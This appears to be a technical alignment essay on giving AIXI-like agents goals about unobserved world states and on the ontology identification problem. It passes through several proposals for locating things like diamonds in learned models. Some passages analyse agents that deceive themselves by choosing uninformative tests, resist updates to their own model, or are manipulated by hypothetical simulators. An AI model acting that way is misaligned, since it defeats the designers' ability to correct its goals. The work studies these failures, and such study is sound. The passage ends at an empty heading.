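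Mennen proves that the agent reaches the supremum under this condition. Each of its choices keeps the supremum within reach, so there is a sequence of policies that match its behaviour for longer and longer and whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Within any one program, continuity makes the utilities of these policies converge to the agent's. The total weight of the programs in which they are not yet close to the agent's shrinks, and because *U* is bounded, so does the effect of those programs on expected utility.

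A designer who rejects the condition can settle for slightly less than the supremum. At the start, the agent picks a policy that comes within a small number ε of it and follows that policy forever. With ε = 0.001, pressing the button in cycle 1,001 is good enough.

The condition is sufficient for a best policy to exist, but not necessary. In the comments, Mennen changes the example so that waiting forever is worth 1, and he adds a third action that lowers utility by 1,000 if the agent takes it before pressing the button. This utility function is still discontinuous, since the third action can come arbitrarily late, but an agent that trusts itself can wait forever. If it might take the third action by mistake, waiting eventually becomes a bad idea. With a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in every cycle, each extra cycle lowers expected utility by about 0.001. By cycle 32, the gain from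 waiting one more cycle has fallen below that, so the agent should press.

### The same choices from a utility function over histories

For a finite life, a utility function over histories can produce exactly the same choices as Mennen's *U*. Anja pointed this out under Mennen's post, although her first version left out the weights of the programs, which Mennen then supplied. Let *h* be a complete history with the actions *a*<sub>1:*m*</sub> and the percepts *e*<sub>1:*m*</sub>, and let ξ(*h*) be the total weight of the programs that output these percepts for these actions. The equivalent history utility is

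$$\bar U(h)=\frac{1}{\xi(h)}\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is the average of *U* over the programs that fit the history, weighted by their posterior probabilities. To prove the equivalence, put *Ū* into Anja's agent, which multiplies the utility of each history by ξ(*h*). The factor cancels the division, leaving

$$\bar U(h)\,\xi(h)=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

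The right-hand side is the innermost sum in Mennen's formula. The two agents assign the same number to every complete history, so their maxima, averages and actions all agree. If ξ(*h*) is 0, no program allows the history, and its utility can be anything. The conversion also works in reverse, because *U* can run *q* on the actions and apply any given history utility to the result.

The recipe is the one for a known POMDP, with programs in the place of states. The difference is that the probabilities now come from the lengths of programs. Suppose only two programs fit the history, and both predict the reading "bright". In a 3-bit program the lamp is lit. In a 5-bit program it is off and a photo covers the lens. If *U* is 1 for a lit lamp, the history utility is

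$$\bar U(\text{bright})=\frac{1\cdot 2^{-3}+0\cdot 2^{-5}}{2^{-3}+2^{-5}}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8$$

If both programs were 3 bits long, the number for "bright" would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. The lamp and the designer's opinion of lamps are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. A person who wrote "0.8 for bright" as a goal would be combining a value and a belief in a single number.

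A comment under *The problem with AIXI* argues that if a designer limits the utility function to a sensory channel, the function will either be wrong or have "a second induction system hidden inside it". The lemma shows that, for goals about unseen facts, this second system would be Solomonoff's whole procedure repeated. To infer facts about the lamp from the percepts, *Ū* again sums over programs and divides by their total weight.

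The lengths also depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. If the program with the lit lamp were 10 bits longer on another machine and its rival's length were unchanged, the history utility would fall from 0.8 to about 0.004. In ordinary prediction, enough data outweighs a difference like this. Here it may never do so, because two programs that output the same percepts for all actions keep the same ratio of weights forever.

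With ordinary rewards, a bad prior such as the dogmatic one does lasting harm because AIXI explores too little to correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) mentions extra exploration as a way to alleviate this, but it would not help when no experiment can distinguish two programs.

### What the conversion hides

Suppose a robot can set the switch for a lamp in a locked cellar once, up or down, and will never learn the result. In a 3-bit program the lamp lights if the switch is up, and in a 5-bit program it lights if the switch is down. Mennen's agent chooses up and expects a score of 0.8. A robot that knew the true program would always light the lamp and score 1. The expected shortfall of 0.2 is the Bayesian regret, which researchers use to measure how much an agent loses by having to learn about its environment. The robot can't reduce this regret by learning, because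 it never sees the lamp.

The equivalent history utility is 0.8 for "up" and 0.2 for "down". *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains that this kind of conversion preserves expected utility but not regret. The agent used for comparison still knows how the percepts arise, but it now calculates the reward as if it did not know the true environment. It therefore also chooses "up" and scores 0.8, so the regret appears to be zero. The robot behaves as before and the cellar is no more likely to be lit, but the regret no longer reflects what the robot is missing.

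The conversion also weakens computability. No program can calculate the weight ξ(*h*) exactly, but it is "lower semicomputable", which means that a program can approach it from below with estimates that never decrease. A computer can do this by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight once that program has output the right percepts. The same method works for the weighted sum of utilities if *U* is never negative and is itself lower semicomputable.

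It does not work for their ratio. In the example with the photo, a computer might find the 3-bit program first and estimate *Ū* at 1, then find the 5-bit program and lower the estimate to 0.8. Another program with a lit lamp would raise it again. The estimates converge, but not necessarily from one side, so a current estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

An agent that has *U* can avoid this problem, because the division cancels when the agent compares actions and it never has to calculate *Ū*. The problem remains for a designer who insists on stating the goal as a function of histories, so Mennen's form is more convenient, even though both forms lead to the same choices.

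### Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter gave a more rigorous treatment of AIXI with general utility functions. They say that their work subsumes the earlier suggestions by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. Their utility functions take only histories as input, not hidden states. Their hypotheses only assign probabilities to percepts for given actions, so they have no working memory for a utility function to inspect. To make their agent care about the lamp in the cellar, a designer would have to build an average like *Ū* into the utility function.

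For finite lives, the lemma supports the claim that histories are general enough. For infinite lives there is a gap, because Wyeth and Hutter require continuity over whole histories, whereas Mennen requires it only over the actions in each program. Suppose a robot watches a lamp and cares only about whether the lamp had a hidden defect at the start. In every program with a defect the lamp eventually goes dark, and in every program without one it stays bright forever. *U* depends only on the program and not on the robot's actions, so it meets Mennen's condition. The equivalent history utility is 1 for endless brightness and 0 for any history with a dark reading, however late. Histories in which the lamp fails later and later converge to endless brightness, but their utilities stay at 0, so the function is discontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter's condition therefore excludes it, although Mennen's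 theorem covers the agent.

Wyeth and Hutter are mainly concerned with hypotheses that stop making predictions. A program may go into an endless loop and never output the next percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and the designer must then assign utilities to histories that end early. They know of no strong argument for this interpretation. Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. One way to evaluate a policy is then the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected utility across all ways of filling in the missing probability.

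The two interpretations can recommend opposite actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle *t* counts 2^-*t* as much, so action 1 is worth 1 in total if the agent always takes it. If ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth only

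$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because 1 is the smallest reward in the example. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better choice.

This choice is implicit in Mennen's formula. Its last sum contains only programs that output all *m* percepts, so a program that stops early adds nothing, whatever its memory contains. If *U* lies between 0 and 1, this has the same effect as giving that program the worst possible score. If an action lit every lamp in a city but also ended the agent's percepts, the agent would count the outcome as 0, although an agent that cares about lamps should welcome it. Defining *U* on interrupted runs as well would fix this, much as Wyeth and Hutter's death interpretation assigns utilities to histories that end early.

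Wyeth and Hutter also show that the pessimistic value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous and both it and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable. The result doesn't automatically extend to goals about hidden facts, because *Ū* generally lacks the required property. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

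### When no program matches the world

Mennen's agent acts on the facts in the programs that fit its percepts. Whether these are also the facts of the real world depends on how much weight the true program has. Suppose the true program is 100 bits long, and a false program that outputs the same percepts as the true one for every action is 90 bits long. The false program then has 1,024 times as much weight. The agent will plan almost entirely for the lamps in the false program, and no experience will correct it.

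If the world is too complex for any program to reproduce, the true description gets no weight. This would happen if the world contained AIXI itself, since no program can compute AIXI's choices, and an agent smaller than its world faces a similar difficulty. The agent may still forecast its percepts successfully, because Solomonoff's method predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor. But *U* is then applied to the states of approximate programs, which keep their weight because they predict percepts, whether or not they represent the lamps correctly.

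A percept maximiser has some protection here. Let *P* be the true probabilities of the percepts under a policy and *Q* the model's probabilities. For any utility function *u* of the percepts with values between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[u]-\mathbb{E}_Q[u]\big|\;\le\;\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

where *A* ranges over all sets of percept sequences. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.01 about the probability of such a set, it is wrong by at most 0.01 about the expected utility. No similar inequality holds for a utility function over programs. A model can give every percept exactly the right probability and contain a thousand lit lamps where the world has none.

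Wyeth and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's mixture can be seen as an effective way to combine predictions, without assuming that any hypothesis in it is true. This is enough for a utility function over histories, which requires only the combined prediction. It helps Mennen little, because *U* is evaluated on the contents of individual hypotheses, and if those are merely useful fictions, the lamps in them are not real.

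The best reply is that good predictions usually require a model of the things that cause the percepts. A program that leaves out the dust under a sofa will predict wrongly as soon as the robot moves the sofa. Even before that, a program in which dust settles everywhere may well be shorter than one that makes an exception for the space under sofas. People believe in dust they have not seen for much the same reason. The reply works well for facts that follow the same laws as observed things and would leave traces if someone looked. It has little force for a sealed cellar whose contents affect nothing outside, because a program can be shorter if it leaves the contents out.

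It also requires a utility function that tolerates small errors. If *U* falls gradually as the amount of dust increases, a model that is wrong by one grain is almost as good as a correct one. But if *U* depends on whether the number of grains is odd or even, the same model may rank every action backwards. The objection therefore shows that Mennen's formula does not work for every bounded *U*, though it may still work for a narrower class of goals. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly holds that an agent cannot learn to pursue an unobservable reward without some assumptions about it.

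The reply works only if *U* gives similar scores to two programs whenever one approximates the other well. Mennen's continuity condition does not guarantee this, since it compares different actions within the same program. To check the requirement for dust, a designer would have to say when two programs with entirely different code contain the same amount of dust.

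## Why diamonds cannot be found in an arbitrary program

The standard version of the problem uses diamond rather than dust, because people may disagree about what counts as dust and diamond has a much sharper definition. *Diamond maximizer*, an AI alignment article on Arbital, poses the problem of writing a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on a computer larger than physics allows. A carbon atom counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, whatever its number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend as diamond.

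The definition wrongly excludes the atoms on a diamond's surface and includes the central atom of every molecule of neopentane, a gas. But a maximiser would gain little by making neopentane, since only one in five of its carbon atoms counts. Arbital's version of the problem allows any sharp definition, as long as people would call the result of maximising it diamond.

Because the goal is so simple, the complexity of human values can't explain a failure. The easiest version of the problem also places the agent's computer outside the world and assumes that no other agent tries to predict it. The main remaining difficulty is probably ontology identification, which means finding the things in a model that a goal refers to. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two reasons why this is hard. Programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, because physics may be incomplete.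 Even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

### The argument and its premises

Mennen's formula needs a utility function that can find diamond in any world program. The argument that nobody knows how to write one has three premises:

1. AIXI keeps a program if its output matches the history, and weights it by its length. Nothing else about the program affects its weight.
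2. The output of a program does not determine how the program represents the world.
3. The designer must write the utility function before anyone knows which programs will match.

If all three are true, the designer needs a general rule for reading the amount of diamond off a program, and Arbital states that there is none. A percept maximiser doesn't need one. Every program's output has the format of the agent's sensors, so the designer knows which bits represent the webcam image, but the rest of the program's memory has no agreed format.

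The premise about weights follows from AIXI's formula and understates the problem. Adding a 20-bit label to a program to mark where it stores diamonds would not change the program's output, but it would divide its weight by 2^20, or about a million. AIXI's prior therefore gives less weight to programs that are easier to read.

### Two programs for one balance

A small example supports the premise about representation. A balance has two pans, and each can hold one diamond. The agent has a button for each pan. Pressing it adds a diamond if the pan is empty and removes the diamond if the pan is full. The agent sees only whether the balance is tilted or level. Both pans start empty.

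Program A stores one bit for each pan, set to 1 if the pan is full. The left button flips the first bit and the right button flips the second. The program outputs "tilted" if the bits differ.

Program B stores one bit for the left pan and one bit for the tilt. The left button flips both bits, and the right button flips only the tilt bit. The program outputs "tilted" if the tilt bit is 1.

| Pans | Memory of A | Memory of B | Output of both |
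|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 00 | 00 | level |
| Left full | 10 | 11 | tilted |
| Right full | 01 | 01 | tilted |
| Both full | 11 | 10 | level |

The two programs' outputs agree at the start, and every button press changes both, so they agree for every sequence of actions. No experiment with this balance can distinguish A from B.

Suppose the designer has A in mind and writes a utility function that counts the 1s in the memory. The count is correct in A, but in B it gives two diamonds when only the left pan is full and one when both are full, so an agent that relied on B would stop at one diamond. The correct rule for B takes the first bit and adds 1 if the two bits differ. Applied to A, this rule makes the same mistakes.

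An even simpler program, C, stores only the tilt and flips it whenever the agent presses either button. Its output also matches, but its memory is the same for two empty pans as for two full ones. Mennen's utility function also receives the actions, so it could calculate the number of diamonds by counting presses, but only if the designer already knew what the buttons do.

A camera pointed at the left pan would rule out C but not A or B, because both store the state of that pan. A program must therefore track more of the world to fit richer observations. Soares similarly finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. But programs that fit the same observations can still use different formats, and Soares leaves open how to find that part reliably.

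Larger programs can be far harder to decode. Arbital describes one that simulates a large universe, locates a superintelligent civilisation that evolves there, and motivates it to predict AIXI's percepts. To find the diamonds in AIXI's own world, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, interpret its thoughts and identify a concept resembling diamond. The civilisation would also need to have already calculated how much diamond AIXI's world contains. A function that looked for carbon atoms would instead count diamonds in the simulated universe, such as those in the civilisation's jewellery.

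Arbital offers this program only as a possibility and does not argue that it would be short enough to have much weight. If its weight is negligible and the utility function is bounded, rating it wrongly does little harm. Still, the example shows that a program can have excellent output without containing anything like a readable list of atoms.

### Writing the function in advance

Whether the designer can write the utility function early depends on what they already know about the environment. Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible if designers know nothing about the environment, but adds that they could not write a good function of observations in that case either. He considers the physical world partly known, so a designer could supply specifications that the utility function would match to structures in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching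 exist and does not discuss their details, so his proposal presupposes a solution to ontology identification.

The designer might instead wait until the agent has learned its model, and then look inside it. As de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they understand the ontology. They usually understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that an agent has learned from experience.

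AIXI also has no single winning program to inspect. A and B remain consistent with any amount of data from the balance, as do infinitely many other programs. For a bounded utility function, labelling a finite number of programs that together have nearly all the weight would be enough. But someone would have to understand every one of them, and might have to start again when new data shifted the weight to others.

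### Existing and being specifiable

A suitable utility function already exists in the mathematical sense, since a function is any assignment of outputs to inputs. One such function applies the correct rule for A to A, the correct rule for B to B, and so on for every program in which the amount of diamond is well defined. Mennen's formula would work with this function, so Arbital's conclusion that AIXI's design permits only goals about sensory input is too strong.

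However, a designer needs a finite text that specifies this function, and knowing that the function exists does not provide one. Similarly, a correct list of next year's winning lottery numbers exists, but knowing this does not help anyone buy the right ticket.

It is also too easy to show that a decoding function exists. For program A, one function gives two diamonds whenever both pans are empty. With no restriction on the decoding rules, a function can be chosen to find any number of diamonds in any program. The designer needs a criterion for which function is correct. In the balance example, the criterion came from the story about the pans, which gave each bit its meaning.

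An unlimited computer could run every program and record every bit, but we would still need a criterion for deciding which bits stand for diamond. Defining an unbounded agent therefore does not automatically produce a general rule, although this argument does not prove that no such rule exists.

### AIXI-atomic

A designer could avoid the unknown format by allowing only hypotheses written in a known format. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of classical atoms. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four atoms, all of type 6.

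Arbital makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the programmers have patched the classical laws to fit everything they have observed. Unpatched, those laws wrongly predict, for example, that hot objects radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The second is that the agent has a bridge rule that translates the simulated light reaching its webcam into webcam data.

Otherwise the agent works like AIXI, but it takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond instead of the highest expected reward.

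This should produce a great deal of diamond in a world of classical atoms. In the real world, the agent will eventually see the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, which the patched laws do not predict. A hypothesis could list each surprising result as an exception, but the list would grow with the data. Another hypothesis is that the world contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. If describing this computer takes a million extra bits, then after several million bits of surprising data, this hypothesis is much shorter than the one that lists exceptions.

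This hypothesis predicts the experiments very well. But Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn in *Embedded Agency* that an agent may predict well and still estimate unobserved quantities badly if none of its hypotheses is true. AIXI-atomic is an extreme example, because it could predict quantum experiments almost perfectly and still be wrong about every diamond in the world.

The agent now tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imagined computer. In its model, a diamond in the real world is only a pattern in the computer's memory, so making another one adds nothing to the count unless it affects the atoms outside. Arbital says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave. It might try to influence the outer universe through the computer it believes is simulating its surroundings.

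### Zero probability and constant utility

AIXI-atomic gives quantum universes a probability of 0. Simply adding them to its hypotheses would not help if the utility function found no type-6 objects in them and gave them all the same utility *c*. Let *Q* be the set of quantum universes. The expected utility of a policy π is then

$$\sum_{h}P(h)\,U(h,\pi)=c\,P(Q)+\sum_{h\notin Q}P(h)\,U(h,\pi)$$

The term *cP*(*Q*) is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. An agent that assigns *Q* probability 0 divides all the other probabilities by 1 − *P*(*Q*). This multiplies the last sum by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the two agents choose the same policies.

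Suppose quantum universes have a probability of 99.9% and *c* is 0. One plan makes ten tonnes of diamond if the world is quantum and none otherwise. Another makes nothing in a quantum world, but one gram in the atomic universe outside the computer. If utility is measured in grams, the first plan scores 0 and the second scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, giving up a 99.9% chance of ten tonnes of diamond for a 0.1% chance of one gram.

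Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, and the equation shows that this describes its choices exactly. A better set of hypotheses is therefore not enough, because the utility function must also identify diamond in the new hypotheses.

A programmer today could write the function in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. Soares similarly argues that an agent meant to surpass its programmers' scientific knowledge should not depend on current physics being correct.

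### Rebinding and multi-level maps

On learning nuclear physics, a more sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are really atoms whose nuclei contain six protons, and would count those. Arbital calls the task of specifying this behaviour the utility rebinding problem and gives no candidate formula for it. Rebinding is easy when a known law connects the old term with the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives an example in which utility depends on temperature and temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so utility depends on the movement of atoms. Such a connection is hard to find when the agent has replaced its model and nobody has supplied a law.

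People often keep their values when their theory of physics changes, without noticing that they have done so. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is possible because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. The transition isn't always smooth, though. Arbital compares AIXI-atomic to someone who hears that only atoms and the void are real and wonders where that leaves love. On this account, human desires respond to the mind's usual picture of a person, not to a picture of atoms.

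This suggests attaching utility to a higher level of a multi-level map, a model that describes the same things in more or less detail. In Arbital's example, an agent thinks about an aeroplane's wings when it does aerodynamics, about atoms when it does chemistry and about nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. Any agent with limited computing power needs something similar, because it cannot track every atom.

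Such an agent would face the rebinding problem long before it discovered new physics. A one-gram diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. An agent that at first listed them all could save memory by storing only the stone's size, shape, position and crystal structure. Its physics would not change, but a utility function that counted type-6 objects would return zero.

Multiplying the stone's volume by about 1.76 × 10^23 atoms per cubic centimetre fixes the problem in this case, but nothing so simple would fix AIXI-atomic. The contrast supports *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, which argues that ontology identification covers many problems of different difficulty. One broad category in the thesis is changes in a model's granularity, or level of detail.

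Even the simple repair is not exact. Cutting a diamond in two leaves its total volume unchanged, but the atoms on the new surfaces no longer have four carbon neighbours. An agent that counted atoms with four carbon neighbours would therefore prefer a large crystal to the same volume of diamond powder, while an agent that measured volume would be indifferent. Demski and Garrabrant note that such disagreements between levels may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or may show that one of the models needs revision. They add that standard probability theory does not explain very well how the levels relate.

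In a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, an online article on the same topic, a reader proposes that an agent could always keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models beside it, so that it could still use the old utility function. But the agent would have to update the old model with what it learned from the new ones, which again requires a translation between them. Without one, the old model might come to include a giant computer to account for new physics, as AIXI-atomic's does.

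### Whether carbon-14 counts

Rebinding can also raise questions that the old model could not express. A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons, like carbon-12, but eight neutrons instead of six. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier. AIXI-atomic represents both as type 6, so its utility function leaves open whether the difference matters, but a utility function defined over nuclei has to settle this. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knows about neutrons can add such a clause.

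Arbital treats this as a value judgement and compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning how much people should care about it. Someone who values people might redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex, and they lack recursive language. Someone could know all these facts and still be unsure how much chimpanzees matter, yet any precise new definition will imply an answer.

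Part of the problem may not require such judgements. Arbital suggests first working out how an agent would rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, then how it could identify unclear cases and ask its programmers about them. Leaving those cases to chance would be risky, because a maximiser will make whatever satisfies the definition with the fewest resources. If a careless definition of "person" included some simple object, the agent might fill the world with copies of that object.

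To ask the programmers, the agent must find them in its model. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, the same problem arises. A commenter on Arbital's article objects that this happens only when the designer defines things directly in the agent's ontology. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from its percepts what "programmer" refers to could use the same method again after its physics changed. On this view, the problem is largely an artefact of the diamond example, because diamond is so simple to define that designers are tempted to write the definition by hand.

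This objection weakens the case for a handwritten description of diamond, since the designer could write a learning procedure instead. But the procedure must connect percepts to something inside a program. In the balance example, A and B output the same percepts for every action, so a procedure that used only percepts could not identify which bits represent the diamonds. The commenter also agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

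## Proposals for locating facts in a learned model

Every proposal for finding diamonds in a learned model adds an assumption to the evidence from percepts. Some restrict the form of the model, and others rely on a second model, human answers or a known file. The two-pan balance is a useful test for several of them. Program A stores one bit for each pan, program B stores the left pan and the tilt, and program C stores only the tilt, but all three output the same readings.

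### Matching a description

Hibbard defines utility in two steps. The agent first looks for the program that best explains its history *h*:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* produces the observations in *h* when it receives the actions in *h*. A matching procedure then searches this program for something that fits the designer's description, which could be a name, a photograph or a list of properties. The result is a utility function *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*) that can depend on *z*, the sequence of the program's internal states. Because the program may involve chance, the agent averages over the internal sequences that fit the history:

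$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)\qquad\text{with } q=\lambda(h)$$

In Hibbard's examples, the model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others from one step to the next. One example has a hidden variable *s* that is true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent's sensor shows *s*, but the agent can also make the sensor show any value it likes, so it has a simple delusion box. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess from the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed".

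The agent can discover that *s* and the sensor reading are distinct. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the old value returns, so something other than the sensor must have stored it. The description therefore matches *s*. With a clear sensor, the agent predicts *s* correctly in three steps out of four and has an even chance in the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overrides the sensor, it can only guess, and the average is 0.5. (If the agent must choose each guess before it sees the current reading, as in Hibbard's general set-up, the first figure drops to 0.75.) The agent therefore has a reason to keep checking the sensor. An occasional override would not lower its average, since one clear reading after each change is enough until the next change.

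The formula uses the same history *h* to fit the model and to evaluate the outcome. Taken literally, an agent comparing possible futures refits its model to each one and scores that future with the refitted model. The agent can then raise its score by deceiving itself. An agent that averages over all its models cannot expect to gain by steering its later beliefs, but this doesn't hold for an agent that uses only the most probable model.

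Suppose two models fit a robot's history. A cellar lamp is lit in one model, which has probability 0.4, and dark in the other, which has probability 0.6. The robot cannot change the lamp, but it can run a test. It predicts the results with both models and scores each future 1 if the lamp is lit in whichever model is then more probable, and 0 if it is dark. Without a test, the dark model stays ahead and the score is 0. A perfect test puts the lit model ahead with probability 0.4. A poor test might always give the result "lit" for a lit lamp, and give it 60% of the time for a dark one. The probability of this result is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, and it raises the lit model's probability to 0.4/0.76, or about 0.53, which puts that model ahead. The robot therefore expects a score of 0.76 from the poor test and 0.4 from the perfect one, so it chooses the poor test. An agent that averaged over both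 models would expect 0.4 in every case.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) avoids this by fitting the model to an earlier history *h*<sub>*m*</sub> and using that one model to predict and score every history that extends *h*<sub>*m*</sub>. The poor test is then useless, because the dark model scores every future as 0. However, the agent treats its best model as certain. In the earlier kitchen example, the clean-kitchen program had a probability of 2/3. An agent that used only this program would expect 0.4 from visiting the kitchen first and 0.8 from staying in the hall, so it would never check the kitchen. Hibbard therefore adds a training phase, in which a different utility function rewards the agent for learning. He also warns that the agent may try to prevent later updates to its model, because they would change the utility function it now maximises.

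The matching can also fail. In another of Hibbard's examples, a computer search tried 1,458 combinations of rules and starting values. Only one set of rules reproduced the observed sequence, apart from a version that swapped two inputs, so the hidden variable was easy to identify. With the balance, however, A, B and C all fit the readings perfectly. In a network language like Hibbard's, A and B each need three "exclusive or" operations, which output 1 if their two inputs differ, and C needs only two. The agent therefore selects C, the shortest. C has no variable for the left pan, so a description of a diamond in that pan matches nothing. Hibbard accepts that a description may match no variable or several. If it matches none, he says, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears.

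### Translating from an older model

A designer who understands one model could write the utility function for it and translate the function whenever the agent adopts a new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives a translation method for finite-state POMDPs. For each action *x*, a table *T*<sup>*x*</sup> holds the transition probabilities, and a single table *A* holds the observation rule.

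The translation is a table φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state with utility 1, and otherwise corresponds to one with utility 0, its utility is 0.7. A second table ψ translates old states into new ones.

To choose the tables, the method compares two ways of making the same prediction. One way is to use the new model directly. The other is to translate the new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree, and so should predictions of percepts and predictions that start from the old model. The search therefore minimises

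$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

The index 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the tables. It is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as the second approximates the first less well. The paper's formula has different percept terms, but the tables in those terms are not always compatible, so the version here follows the paper's verbal description.

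De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. The best result from ten random starts maps the new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 to the old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and splits the new middle cell about equally between old cells 2 and 3. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and all other cells get 0, as desired.

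This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. A goal of standing in the third old cell would be harder to translate, since that cell looks just like the second. The same table would give a utility of 1 to the fourth new cell and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would go to the fourth, which is a sensible interpretation.

In the balance example, suppose the designer has written a utility function for A that counts diamonds, and the agent switches to B. The formula gives a mismatch of 0 to two translations, the correct one and one that exchanges "both full" with "both empty" and "left full" with "right full", because every button press and reading still comes out right under this exchange. An agent with the wrong translation would empty both pans and count two diamonds. Comparing the starting states would rule out the wrong translation, since both pans start empty,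 but the formula does not include starting states.

If the agent switches to C, the best translation maps "level" to an even mixture of two empty pans and two full ones, which is worth one diamond on average. "Tilted" is also worth one diamond, so the agent no longer has any reason to press a button.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He suggests that in practice a programmer might have the utility function translated into all the agent's possible ontologies before switching the agent on. This would supply the function that Mennen's formula lacks. But the criterion assumes that the new model has nearly the same structure as the old one. That is plausible for a slightly longer corridor and much less so for a change from classical atoms to quantum fields.

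### Pointing at a cause

A designer could also limit the hypotheses to a language that shows what causes what. Dynamic Bayesian networks are a simple example. The language can be general enough to explain any computable sequence of percepts without accepting every program as an explanation. The designer could then define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. A procedure would trace the camera readings in labelled pictures back to a common cause in the network. Nobody would have to know in advance how the agent represents diamond, which might turn out to be category 803,844 in a list the agent compiled itself.

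However, a picture has many causes, including the diamond, the light, the lens and the sensor. A photograph of a diamond can also produce the same picture when no diamond is in front of the camera. Varying the lenses and viewpoints, and labelling photographs as false examples, would exclude some wrong answers. But the network could also simulate another program that makes the predictions, in which case its variables might represent memory cells instead of diamonds. Even the balance is ambiguous, because the reading "tilted" comes from two pan variables in A and from one tilt variable in B.

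Instead of using pictures, a program could search the network for the structure of diamond. It would look for clusters of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, each joined by shared electrons to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. It could repeat the search after every change to the model. The designer would still need to know roughly how the model represents particles, and this description would exclude carbon-14.

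Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that pointing at causes may fail for very capable agents. Such an agent might predict that a distant superintelligent civilisation will run many simulations of agents with exactly the same percepts as its own. The agent cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy. If it believes that there is one original and 999 copies, and that it is equally likely to be any of them, it is 99.9% sure that the cause of its pictures lies in the civilisation's computer. The civilisation decides what produces the pictures in its simulations, so it also decides what "diamond" refers to. It can do this without contacting the agent, as long as the agent expects it to run the simulations.

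This objection is strong if the agent gives each copy equal probability, but if its prior gives all the simulations together a probability of 1%, the crystal remains the most probable cause. The agent could also ask its programmers whenever the best plan depends on which possible cause is the real one. But if it identifies its programmers as whatever caused its code, the simulators could fit that description too.

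### Concepts that two models must share

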